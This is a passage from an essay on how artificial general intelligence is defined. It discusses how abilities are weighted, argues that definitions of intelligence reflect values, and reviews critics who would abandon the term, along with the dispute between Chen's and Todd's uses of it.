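Nobody can prove that one set of weights is correct, but the choice only matters when two systems are close. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The example assistant is likewise more general than AlphaGo under any weights a reasonable person would choose. But when the assistant is compared with the system that scores 0.80 on all ten abilities, equal weights produce a tie, and giving slightly more weight to memory puts the other system ahead.

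### Values, and giving up the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that these choices express values. They say that calling something intelligent, like calling it healthy, both describes and evaluates it. A definition based on economically valuable work treats other work as less important, so a system's skill at caring for its owner's elderly father might not count if families usually do this unpaid. A definition that leaves out physical tasks ranks the mind above the body. Most definitions also treat intelligence as skill at achieving goals and ignore the ability to judge which goals are worth having. Under those definitions, an assistant that asks an executive whether she wants to send an angry letter would not count as more intelligent for asking, even if she valued the question.

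People choose which abilities to count toward general intelligence based on their values, but whether the assistant has those abilities is a factual question. Two people who disagree completely about the worth of office work can watch the assistant place twelve chairs and agree that the chairs don't fit.

Some critics would rather give up the term. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends that a wider range of people choose more specific and more varied goals. If researchers need one shared goal, it suggests supporting and benefiting human beings, which is hardly more precise than AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a miscellaneous collection of abilities, so the answer to the question in the Nature article's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

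In *AGI considered harmful*, Milan reproduces a comparison by his correspondent Andrew Conner. Someone in the 19th century might have imagined an "artificial general machine". Machines became far better than people at digging, roughly equal at washing dishes and barely able to sew clothes, so it is meaningless to ask when they overtook people at mechanical work. Milan notes that people often call AGI badly defined and then predict when it will arrive.

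A commenter on Milan's post was sure that o3 was not AGI and joked that Charles Babbage's 19th-century calculating engine might as well qualify. A term can be vague and still have clear cases, so vagueness alone is not a good reason to drop it.

Dropping the term "AGI" would remove much of the disagreement between Chen and colleagues and Todd, because they use it for different things. Chen and colleagues mean the flexible competence of an ordinary person, while Todd means the ability to match skilled people at most cognitive tasks. Both sides accept that AI can do expert work in several fields, and neither claims that it can do almost every job.

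Some disagreements would remain even if people stopped using the term "AGI". Todd worries that announcing AGI now will make people complacent, because they will expect future systems to change the world as little as present ones have. He thinks that AI able to do almost everything would act less like a tool and more like a new supply of workers, and could speed up economic growth enormously. Whether that prediction is right doesn't depend on what anyone calls the system. Feser would still deny that any computer understands a letter.

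Other disagreements would persist under new terms. Todd would prefer to discuss AI that can automate coding, AI research, or most economically important remote work. Whether AI can automate coding is fairly easy to check in a particular company. For remote work, somebody has to decide which work is important and how much of it counts as "most", and whether the example assistant qualifies would still depend on those decisions.
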